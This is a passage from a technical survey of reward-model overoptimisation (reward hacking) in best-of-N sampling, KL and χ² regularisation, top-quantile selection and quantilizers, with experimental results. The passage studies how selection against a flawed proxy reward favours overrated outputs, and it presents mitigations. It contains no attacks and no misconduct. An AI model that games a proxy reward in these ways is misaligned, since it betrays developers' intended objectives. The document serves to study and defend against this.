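The bound for plain best-of-N depends on the worst error. The soft bound has an average under the square root, which runs from the mean squared error when β is large to the largest squared error when β is close to zero. Softening can therefore reduce the error term considerably if most errors are small and a few are large. The last term is the loss from not always choosing the top candidate. When the reward model makes no errors, only this term remains, and plain best-of-N has the better bound.

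A smaller upper bound does not prove that the actual regret is smaller, and for language models these bounds are usually too loose to be useful. If $\hat p$ and $p^*$ are both one in 10,000, the expression in brackets is 200. The bound for plain best-of-N is then below 1, the largest possible regret, only if every error is below 0.005.

Aminian and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence. They used Olmo-2 1B, a small open model, to draw up to 256 candidate answers to each prompt from the Attaq safety dataset. A language model then judged how harmless the chosen answers were. Selecting with ArmoRM, a strong reward model, raised the normalised harmlessness score from about 0.5 to above 0.8. With Beaver, a weaker reward model, plain best-of-N got worse at large N, and softening reduced the decline. But all the scores with Beaver stayed within a few hundredths of 0.5, so a better reward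 model helped far more than softening did.

### A test on robot actions

A robotics test found a similarly limited benefit. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each planning step, the model proposed N short sequences of actions. A simulator predicted each result and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the sequence with the highest score. The test covered 60 simulated tasks, each repeated ten times.

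Khattar and colleagues gave the scoring simulator one of three faults: it misplaced objects by about 10 cm, assumed the arm responded too weakly to commands, or assumed it responded too strongly. The robot's actual environment stayed the same. Averaged over the three faults, going from N = 1 to N = 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a simulator without faults. More candidates still helped overall, but the faults removed about half the gain.

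Some groups of tasks did show a decline. When the simulator assumed too strong a response, safe completion on the hardest tasks near people fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75. On a task of handing over a drink can, with object positions misplaced, safe completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, and the drink-can figures come from only ten attempts each, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

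Their analysis of individual decisions gives better evidence of the mechanism. They took saved decisions with 75 candidates each, discarded every candidate that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe, and chose the best remaining candidate among the first N. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions at N = 5 and in 161 at N = 75. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions that the N = 5 count excludes because the simulator predicted all of the first five candidates to be unsafe. Still, the result shows why a safety filter that relies on the same faulty predictions is not enough.

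At N = 75, they then compared plain selection with soft selection at four strengths. The table gives the strength with the highest rate of safe completion for each fault:

| Fault in the simulator | Safe completion, plain | Safe completion, soft | Violations, plain | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced objects | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Response too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
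| Response too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

Khattar and colleagues call this a "modest mitigation". The best strength differed between faults, and they chose it using the same episodes they report, which tends to exaggerate the gain. With 600 episodes per setting, each completion rate is also uncertain by about three percentage points either way.

For two of the faults, soft selection with a faulty simulator did better than plain selection with a perfect one, which reached 49.8%. If this isn't chance, the benefit of soft selection cannot come only from avoiding the simulator's errors. The score covers only the next five control steps, so even with a perfect simulator it is only a proxy for completing the task, and always choosing the top-scoring candidate may be too greedy.

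They also tried to correct the score by refitting its safety and progress weights to results from the accurate simulator. For the two faults in the arm's response, they fitted the weights on only three tasks and tested them on the other 57. Safe completion rose from 52.3% to 53.9% when the simulated arm responded too strongly, but fell from 54.2% to 48.8% when it responded too weakly. Calibrating the score on a few true-reward labels can therefore make selection worse when the labelled cases do not represent the rest.

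## Capping how much any output's probability may rise

KL divergence averages the logarithms of the density ratios, so a rare output adds little to it even when its ratio is very large. Best-of-N caps every ratio at N, but this cap rises with each extra sample. A developer can instead set the cap separately from the number of samples, either by penalising χ² divergence in place of KL or by sampling at random from a fixed top fraction of the base distribution.

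### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

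Their construction starts from a high threshold $t$ on the proxy reward. It raises the total probability of all outputs above $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$, and scales down the rest slightly to compensate. Every output above the threshold scores more than $t$, so together they add at least $c$ to the average proxy reward. If their original probability was $q$, the KL cost is at most

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,q}$$

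plus a term that vanishes as $t$ grows. With an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to $t$, so the cost levels off. With a heavy tail it grows more slowly than $t$, and the cost shrinks to nothing. Since $c$ can be any number, the proxy reward has no upper limit.

For a numerical case, suppose the proxy reward follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails, and averages zero under the base model. Kwa and colleagues use this distribution as an illustration and raise the probability above the threshold to $t^{-0.8}$:

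| Threshold | Base probability above it | New probability above it | Average proxy reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $1.1\times10^{-6}$ | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 570 |
| 10,000 | $1.1\times10^{-12}$ | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 360,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $1.1\times10^{-18}$ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 230 million |

The proxy reward keeps rising while the KL divergence falls towards zero, but the outputs do not improve. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average cannot stay above the base value as the KL divergence approaches zero, whether or not the proxy's errors are independent of the true reward.

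In the table's last row, 99.998% of outputs still follow the base distribution, so the developer gets a very high measured reward but almost no improvement over the base model. This failure is harmful only if the rare extreme outputs are very damaging.

Heavy tails also make the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ infinite for every β, so the exponential tilt does not exist and the KL-regularised objective has no maximum. The result of training then depends on the details of the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL both grow without limit, in which case the true reward could still rise. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, where they argue informally that the optimiser would lower the quality of ordinary outputs to allow more extreme scores.

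### When a KL penalty is enough

The same paper gives a case where a KL penalty does work. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The form of the tilt shows why. When the proxy reward is the true reward $v$ plus an error $x$, the weight splits into two factors:

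$$e^{(v+x)/\beta} = e^{v/\beta}\,e^{x/\beta}$$

Because $v$ and $x$ are independent, the first factor changes the distribution of the true reward exactly as it would if there were no errors. Suppose both follow a standard normal distribution. At β = 0.5, the tilt raises the average true reward by 2 and the average error by 2, and the KL divergence is 4. With an error-free reward model, the same KL divergence would raise the average true reward by 2.8.

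Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker versions of it are not enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right except on outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, yet nearly all the highest scores go to these mediocre outputs. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward of the selected outputs tends to 0 as selection becomes stricter. The limit is actually 1, because outputs with a true reward near 1 need slightly less noise to reach a given score, but stronger selection stops helping in either case.

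They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts that Llama 7B-chat generated. The OpenAssistant model's scores also looked normal on 30,000 sequences of random tokens, while Starling's scores on those sequences were ambiguous.

Samples of this size give little information about the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with very high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's texts, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only 0.026 in average reward. Sampling only from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's outputs would have the same KL divergence and raise the average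 reward far more.

This is fairly good evidence that the catastrophic case did not apply to these two models. But a search cannot cover the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and light-tailed scores do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Light tails also do not prevent ordinary overoptimisation, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true reward are not independent in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

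Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the catastrophic case, but it can create a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as for a trading agent whose largest gains and losses matter most. It also does not prevent a bounded error from dominating the result, as in the earlier one-in-a-million example.

### Linear weights from a χ² penalty

In the table above, χ² divergence rises steeply while KL falls, because χ² squares the density ratio instead of taking its logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for penalising χ² for this reason. The objective becomes

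$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\chi^2$$

Let $w$ be an output's density ratio. Giving the output slightly more probability gains its reward $r$ and costs $\beta(w-1)$ in penalty. At the optimum, the net gain must be the same for every output with positive probability, since otherwise moving probability from one output to another would help. So $w$ rises in a straight line with $r$:

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

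The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It also acts as a threshold, because outputs that score below it get zero probability.

In the three-output example, where A, B and C have rewards 0, 0.92 and 2.30, a χ² penalty with β = 1 gives λ = −0.40. The new probabilities are 0.20, 0.53 and 0.27, compared with 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 under the exponential tilt. Both methods give the worst output, A, the same probability, but the χ² penalty moves much less probability to C, where the reward model's error is largest.

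Linear weights cap how much any output's probability can rise. The weights average 1, so λ must be at least the average reward minus β. If all rewards lie between 0 and $R$, no density ratio can therefore exceed $1+R/\beta$. With $R$ = 1 and β = 0.05, the cap is 21, whereas the exponential tilt allows ratios of up to $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. In the one-in-a-million example, at this β, the overrated outputs make up 0.0021% of samples under the χ² penalty and 99.8% under the tilt.

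The penalty also helps against heavy tails. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the average error can rise by at most the square root of the product of χ² and the error's variance under the base distribution. For example, if the error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, its variance is 3, so at a χ² divergence of 1 the average error can rise by at most 1.73. A limit on χ² therefore prevents unlimited proxy reward as long as the error has a finite variance. The bound gives no limit when the tails are heavy enough to make the variance infinite.

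### A guaranteed lower bound on true reward

Penalising χ² has a further justification. Let $r^*$ be the true reward and ε² the reward model's mean squared error on base outputs. The χ² bound limits how far the proxy can overestimate the true reward on average, and the geometric mean of two positive numbers is never more than their arithmetic mean. Together these give, for any distribution π,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac{\beta}{2}(1+\chi^2)-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

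The right-hand side is the χ²-regularised objective minus a constant, so maximising the objective selects the distribution with the highest *guaranteed* true reward. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this approach pessimism in the face of uncertainty, because it ranks distributions by the lowest true reward possible given the error.

The same inequality shows how far the optimum can fall short of any comparator. If $C$ is the comparator's average density ratio, 1 + χ², the shortfall in true reward is at most

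$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ balances them and gives a total of $2\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.01 and $C$ = 4, β should be 0.005 and the shortfall is at most 0.04. No method can guarantee a worst-case shortfall below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, so this choice of β is within a factor of eight of the best possible guarantee. In practice, β is hard to set this way because a developer seldom knows ε or $C$.

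### Training with the penalty: χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues built the χ² penalty into a training method, χPO, which modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model because, under the exponential tilt, an output's reward equals β log w plus a constant. The trainer can therefore replace the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with β times the difference between the policy's log density ratios.

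Under a χ² penalty the reward equals βw plus a constant, but only for outputs that keep some probability. The equation fails for those below the threshold λ. χPO therefore uses a KL penalty as well, which keeps every probability above zero, and the relation becomes

$$r=\beta\,(w+\log w)+\text{constant}$$

χPO mainly changes one line of DPO's code, replacing log w with w + log w. It also clips the difference between two such terms so that very large ratios cannot dominate training.

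The combined penalty makes a large difference for a strongly preferred output. Suppose one output has a density ratio of 1 and another has a reward higher by 1, with β = 0.1. The KL optimum, which DPO aims for, gives the better output a ratio of about 22,000, while the combined penalty gives it 8.8. The added KL term hardly affects this cap. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove the same guarantee with any smaller positive weight on that term.

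Under their main theorem, the number of comparisons needed to match a given comparator grows in proportion to that comparator's own $C$. For DPO, the corresponding number depends on the largest $C$ among all the policies the network can represent, including ones no developer would want. The theorem assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy under the combined penalty. It also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. Huang, Zhan and colleagues regard this factor as unavoidable under the Bradley-Terry model, but it is about 22,000 for $R = 5$, so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much data a developer needs.

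They also examined a popular alternative, which adds an ordinary imitation term to the DPO objective. It has a similar guarantee only if mixtures of allowed policies are also allowed, a condition that neural networks of fixed size do not meet. They showed that the method can still overoptimise when this condition fails.

### Sampling from the χ² optimum

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the χ² optimum without training. It draws N outputs, scores them and finds the value of λ for which their average weight is 1. Finding λ takes little more than sorting the scores. The algorithm then uses rejection sampling, accepting each output with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.

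Suppose five outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the highest possible score is 1, and β = 0.2. If the lowest output gets no weight, the other four weights must add up to 5, which gives λ = 0.375. The weights are then 0, 0.125, 0.625, 1.625 and 2.625. Dividing each by 3.125, the weight of an output that scores 1, gives acceptance probabilities of 0%, 4%, 20%, 52% and 84%. If the algorithm accepts nothing in N attempts, it returns one more output drawn from the base distribution.

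For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most about 1/β, so N needs to exceed 1/β only by a logarithmic factor. An exact sampler for the exponential tilt could need a number of draws that grows exponentially in 1/β.

Once N is large enough, the algorithm's regret bound has the same three terms as above, up to constant factors, and no longer depends on N. Huang and colleagues call the method "scaling-monotonic", but true reward may still fall as N grows if it starts out above the level the bound guarantees. The theorem rules out only a fall below that level, which can happen with best-of-N at large N. The developer can therefore use as much computation as is available and tune only β.

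Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm with four reward models of between 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The base model was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. They used GSM8K, the mathematics and chemistry parts of the multiple-choice test MMLU, and MATH. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples. The table gives the percentage lift in accuracy over the base model, with "pessimism" standing for their algorithm:

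| Reward model | GSM8K, pessimism | GSM8K, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | 0.87 | −5.61 | −0.71 | −5.61 | 3.41 | 3.32 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 5.61 | 4.10 | 14.29 | 7.57 | 18.36 | 15.36 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.03 | 12.12 | 24.48 | 25.41 | 41.47 | 41.74 |
| ArmoRM (7B) | 12.44 | 13.12 | 21.12 | 16.20 | 26.72 | 21.72 |

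The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, where best-of-N did worse than the base model and the new algorithm did not. The margins of error there are about 1. On MMLU and MATH they are about 4 to 6, so most of the other differences could be due to chance. With Llama-RM there was no gain on any test.

The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because Huang and colleagues report it at its best β but leave best-of-N at 8,192 samples, far more than a careful developer would use with a weak reward model. The table therefore supports the claim that χ² regularisation protects against an excessive N, but does not show that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues expect little difference on these tests, because best-of-N is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong. They suggest that the methods might differ more clearly on graded tasks,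 such as judging whether a whole proof is correct and not only its final answer.

### Top-quantile selection

A simpler cap uses only the ranking of the scores. Sriraman and Block penalise the part of each density ratio that exceeds a chosen limit M. Their objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-R\cdot\mathcal{E}_M$$

where $R$ is the highest possible reward and $\mathcal{E}_M$ is the average excess over M from their analysis of best-of-N.

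The optimum is to sample from the base distribution restricted to its top 1/M by proxy reward. Any probability that pushes an output's ratio above M adds at most $R$ per unit in reward and exactly $R$ per unit in penalty, so exceeding the limit never improves the objective. Among distributions that respect the limit, the best one raises the highest-scoring outputs to a ratio of M, then the next highest, until it has used up all the probability, which happens after a share 1/M of the base distribution. With a penalty weight below $R$, exceeding the limit for some outputs could improve the objective, and the solution would be more complicated.

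To sample approximately from this distribution, the developer draws N outputs and picks one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 7 and N = 70, the developer picks from the ten highest-scoring outputs. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so no output can become more than 70/10 = 7 times as likely as under the base model. Doubling N to 140 means picking from the top 20 and leaves the cap at 7. If N is no larger than M, only the highest-scoring output is eligible, and the method is ordinary best-of-N.

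The extra samples raise the average score without loosening the cap. With 70 draws, the chosen output has an average percentile of 0.923, which approaches 0.929 as N grows. Best-of-7 has the same cap and needs a tenth as many samples, but its average percentile is lower, at 0.875.

If $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ is again the share of pairs of base outputs that the reward model misorders, Sriraman and Block prove that the shortfall in win rate against any comparator satisfies

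$$\text{regret}\lesssim M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M+\frac1N$$

where $\mathcal{E}_M$ now belongs to the comparator. The error term grows with M and not with N, so more samples only improve the guarantee. The result is stated for a win rate against the base model itself. Against another opponent, such as a stronger chatbot, the first two terms grow by a factor equal to the opponent's largest density ratio to the base, and the last shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt{M/N}$.

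They also prove that the win-rate regret of χ² regularisation can be arbitrarily many times that of top-quantile selection, even when each method uses its best setting. χ² weights depend on the size of the scores, while a win rate depends only on their order.

Because top-quantile selection ignores the size of the scores, it can give a lower average true reward than a χ² penalty. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates 1% of base outputs by 0.1. Top-quantile selection with M = 100 returns only these outputs, whose average true reward is 0.4. A χ² penalty with β = 0.1 gives all outputs nearly the same weight, because their scores are nearly the same, and keeps the average at the base model's 0.499.

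Sriraman and Block's case for top-quantile selection is entirely theoretical. They expect best-of-N to remain the main method where developers don't need performance to hold up as N grows, since M needs tuning just as N does. A cap also doesn't guarantee an improvement. Kwa and colleagues studied the same kind of selection, keeping only outputs above a reward threshold, and found that under slightly stronger conditions it also fails when errors are heavy-tailed and independent. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the outputs kept returns to the base average.

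### Quantilizers and unknown costs

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed the same selection rule in a 2016 workshop paper on AI agents. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. An agent that maximises profit has no reason to avoid causing a market crash if its objective doesn't mention crashes.

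Taylor's alternative is the quantilizer. *When to use quantilization* defines a *q*-quantilizer as returning a random action from the top proportion $q$ of a base distribution, ranked by the explicit objective. This is top-quantile selection with $q$ = 1/M. The base distribution might describe what human traders do.

Taylor was concerned with harm that the objective leaves out altogether. Let $c(a)$ be the unknown cost of action $a$, which may be zero but never negative. No density ratio exceeds 1/q, so the ratio bound applies with cost in place of reward error:

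$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c]\ \le\ \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[c]$$

If human traders cause a crash once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q$ = 0.1 causes one at most once in 100,000, however profitable crashes are. The developer does not have to know what the harm is or how to measure it.

Quantilizers are also the best agents with this guarantee. If the inequality must hold for every possible cost function, it must hold for one that assigns a cost to a single action and zero to all others, which requires that action's density ratio to be at most $1/q$. The same argument applies to every action, so every ratio is capped at $1/q$. Sampling from the top proportion $q$ of the base distribution gives the highest expected objective under that cap. A comment on the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work, since the KL penalty in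 RLHF already implements the general idea of staying close to a safe policy. On this reading, quantilization suits a developer who can specify a safe policy but knows nothing about the costs except that they are never negative.

The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution has a low average cost. *When to use quantilization* illustrates this assumption with a human teacher, who may forget to include some failures in the reward but should not overlook mistakes they often make themselves. If the base distribution often causes a certain harm, multiplying its average cost by 1/q gives a bound too large to be reassuring. A language model trained on internet text may be a much less safe base than a careful human expert.

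The cap also has to apply to the whole sequence of actions. If an agent chooses from the best tenth of its options at each of six steps, it can make a particular sequence a million times as likely as under the base distribution. The same happens when a developer selects text block by block. Applying one cap of 10 to the whole sequence keeps the original guarantee but leaves far less room for improvement at each step.

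Taylor's result and Sriraman and Block's thus support the same distribution for different reasons. Taylor's bound covers harms of any size, provided they are rare or small enough on average under the base distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen actions are good. Sriraman and Block's bound compares the output with a better policy's, but only by how often it wins, so losing with a disastrous answer counts the same as losing with a slightly worse one.

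### The constructed example with a cap

In the constructed example, with its worthless outputs above 0.99, top-quantile selection has a density ratio of M above the percentile 1 − 1/M. For M up to 100 its average true reward is

$$M\int_{1-1/M}^{0.99}u\,du = 1-\frac{1}{2M}-0.00995\,M$$

The second term is the loss from including imperfect outputs, and the third comes from the worthless ones. Their sum is smallest at M = 7.09, where the average true reward is 0.859.

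For the χ² penalty, let $s$ = 1 − λ be the width of the range of scores that keep some probability. The weights must average 1, which gives $s=\sqrt{2\beta}$ for β up to 0.5. Integrating the true reward against the linear weights gives

$$\left(1-\frac{0.01}{s}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{s}{3}-\frac{0.02}{3}\right)$$

This peaks at $s$ = 0.239, or β = 0.029, where it equals 0.839. The best settings of the four methods compare as follows:

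| Method | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share of worthless outputs | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, β = 0.095 | 0.905 | 0.806 | 10.0% | 10.5 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 9.6% | 10 |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.029 | 0.920 | 0.839 | 8.2% | 8.4 |
| Top-quantile, M = 7 | 0.929 | 0.859 | 7.0% | 7 |

Top-quantile selection does best here because it treats all outputs in the top seventh alike. The other three methods most favour the very highest-scoring outputs, which in this example are the worthless ones. If the reward model were reliable at the very top, treating the top seventh alike would throw away useful information.

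The developer still has to choose the cap M well. At M = 50, the average true reward of top-quantile selection falls to 0.493, barely above the base model's 0.490. But the developer only has to choose M once. With M = 7, the average true reward approaches 0.859 as the number of samples grows, whereas with best-of-N it eventually falls to zero.

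## Penalising unlikely or unfamiliar candidates

A developer can also draw N candidates as in best-of-N, but lower the scores of those that look suspect before returning the highest-scoring one. The density ratio of the output distribution to the base distribution still cannot exceed N. Any further protection depends on how well the penalties target candidates that the reward model overrates.

### Reward plus log-probability

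The cheapest warning sign is a low probability under the base model. The developer scores each candidate by

$$s(y) = r(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Log-probabilities are negative, so rarer outputs receive a larger penalty. The formula is the KL-regularised objective for a method that always returns $y$. Such a method has a density ratio to the base distribution of $1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ at $y$, so its KL divergence from it is $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$.

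Suppose the candidates are outputs A, B and C from the three-output example, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.92 and 2.30. Plain best-of-N returns C. At β = 1.5 the penalised scores are −1.04, −0.46 and −1.15, so the penalised method returns B, where the reward model's error is 0.1 rather than the 0.5 it is on C.

Penalising low log-probability works less well on text, because each token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so longer answers nearly always have lower log-probabilities. Suppose one answer has reward 2.0 and log-probability −40, and another has reward 2.3 and log-probability −60. If the score is reward plus β times log-probability, the first answer wins for any β above 0.015. That is the right choice if the second answer is a strange text that the reward model scores too highly. But if ordinary text averages a log-probability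 of −0.5 per token, the two could also be ordinary answers of 80 and 120 tokens, and the formula would still choose the shorter one despite its lower reward.

Dividing by length would reduce this problem, but the most probable text would still not be typical text. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. That sequence is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, yet it almost never occurs, because there are so many sequences with about 60 heads. A log-probability bonus favours sequences with more heads than usual, although they are no more representative of the coin. In text, the equivalent of 100 heads is an answer that takes the most predictable word at every step.

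Sampling from the exponential tilt avoids this fault, even though it starts from the same objective. The penalised score equals β times an output's log-probability under the tilt, plus a constant. The highest-scoring candidate is therefore the one most probable under the tilt, whereas a sample from the tilt is usually one of the far more numerous typical outputs.

### Tests of the log-probability penalty

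Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2025) tried this penalty in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* and found that it did not improve on best-of-N in most cases. For one question, about actors who started on Broadway, they drew 128 answers from Mistral 7B, an open language model. The answers' negative log-probabilities ranged from 627 to 5,870, so even with β = 0.0001, the penalties for the most and least probable answers differ by 0.52.

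Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) ran a larger comparison in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*. They drew 128 answers per prompt from Mistral 7B and selected among them with five proxy reward models. The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and from the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of a preference dataset by Anthropic. A sixth model, Eurus-RM-7B, provided the gold reward. The table shows how often each method beat plain best-of-N in four of the fifteen combinations of proxy model and prompt set, with ties counting as half a win. The first row gives the rank correlation between the proxy and gold rewards.

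| | AlpacaFarm, OASST | AlpacaFarm, SHP-Large | Harmlessness, SHP-Large | Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy–gold correlation | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| Random candidate | 20.5% | 30.3% | 52.7% | 0.8% |
| Reward plus log-probability | 47.7% | 26.4% | 46.9% | 50.0% |
| Similarity alone | 36.0% | 42.8% | 57.4% | 6.1% |
| Reward plus similarity | 50.6% | 50.2% | 62.2% | 49.9% |
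| Reward plus length term | 52.0% | 50.3% | 54.8% | 50.2% |

The log-probability penalty did not beat best-of-N in any of the fifteen combinations. Tuning on separate prompts always selected β = 0.0001, the smallest value available, which suggests that using no penalty would have worked better.

Ichihara and colleagues attribute the failure to answer length. On the three prompt sets, the correlation between an answer's length and its probability under the base model was between −0.85 and −0.92. Probability was only weakly correlated with the gold reward (−0.22, 0.09 and −0.10). Penalising improbable answers therefore mostly favoured short ones, with little or no gain in quality.

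They responded with a term that does the opposite, penalising short answers more than long ones by subtracting β divided by the number of tokens. At β = 20, a 20-token answer loses 1 and a 200-token answer loses 0.1. This rule matched or beat best-of-N in fourteen of fifteen combinations and scored 49.9% in the other. But it doesn't measure closeness to the base distribution, and the gold reward model may favour long answers, so human judges might not agree with the result.

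A randomised version of the log-probability method did much worse. It picks among the candidates with probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and on AlpacaFarm with OASST it won only 12.6% of comparisons, fewer than a randomly chosen candidate. This is partly because it counts the base distribution twice. If two long answers have equal reward but one is half as probable, that one is half as likely to be among the candidates, and half as likely to be selected when both are.

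That cannot be the whole explanation. At β = 0.0001 the randomised rule should nearly always return the same answer as the deterministic one, which won 47.7%, yet the tuned value was β = 20. The cause may be numerical, since $e^{r/\beta}$ is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic when β is that small. So these results are weak evidence against the randomised method itself.

### Similarity to the other candidates

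Jinnai and colleagues propose measuring closeness by meaning instead of probability. "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" are unrelated outputs as far as KL divergence is concerned, although a reader would hardly notice the difference. Their method converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate network produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is

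$$s(y)=r(y)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}U(y,y_i)$$

where $U$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. At very large β this becomes minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method from speech recognition and translation that returns the candidate most similar on average to the rest.

Suppose three candidates have similarities of 0.9 to one another and rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. A fourth has a reward of 1.4 but a similarity of only 0.2 to the others. Counting each candidate's similarity of 1 to itself, the average similarity is 0.75 for each of the first three and 0.40 for the fourth. If the score is the reward plus β times this average, the scores at β = 1 are 1.75, 1.85, 2.05 and 1.80, so the third candidate is selected. The fourth would be selected at any β below about 0.29.

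The added term also measures a distance between distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. If a method always returns $y$, each candidate's 1/N share of the probability must move to $y$, so there is only one way to move it. With 1 − U as the distance between two answers, the Wasserstein distance is 1 minus the average similarity between $y$ and the candidates. Maximising the score therefore trades reward against Wasserstein distance from the sampled answers.

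To check what the term measures, Jinnai and colleagues correlated average similarity and log-probability with each answer's distance from the centre of the embeddings for its prompt. On AlpacaFarm, using the ten main directions of variation, the correlation was −0.85 for average similarity and 0.08 for log-probability. A strong correlation for average similarity is almost guaranteed, because it is computed from the same embeddings as the distance. The log-probability result is more informative, because it shows that log-probability hardly indicates whether an answer's content is unusual for the prompt.

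In their experiments, the combined score beat both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding in most settings, as measured by a gold reward model. Models trained with DPO also scored higher when the preferred answers were chosen by the combined score rather than by best-of-N. The best β varied from 0.05 to 20 across datasets and reward models, but as few as ten development prompts were enough to find a value that beat best-of-N.

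In Ichihara and colleagues' results, the win rate depended heavily on the reward model. The large gain, to 62.2%, came on harmlessness prompts with SHP-Large, whose scores were almost unrelated to the gold reward. Best-of-N did slightly worse there than picking a candidate at random, and selecting by similarity alone won 57.4%. On AlpacaFarm, the combined method won between 49.0% and 50.7% with all five reward models. With 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so these results do not differ reliably from 50%.

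Choosing a central answer works like a majority vote and has similar weaknesses. The similarity term favours a mistake if most candidates make it, and penalises a correct answer that takes an unusual approach.

Jinnai et al. and Yu et al. both object to the amount of computation needed to compare every pair of candidates, which grows with N². Cosine similarity avoids this problem because a candidate's average similarity to the others equals the dot product of its normalised embedding with the average normalised embedding. The developer can compute that average once and compare each candidate with it.

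### A worst-case justification

Ichihara and colleagues justify both kinds of penalty as protection against an adversary who may change the rewards within limits. For the KL penalty they use a 2022 result by Brekelmans and colleagues. Let $d(y)$ be the amount by which the proxy overestimates the reward of output $y$. Then

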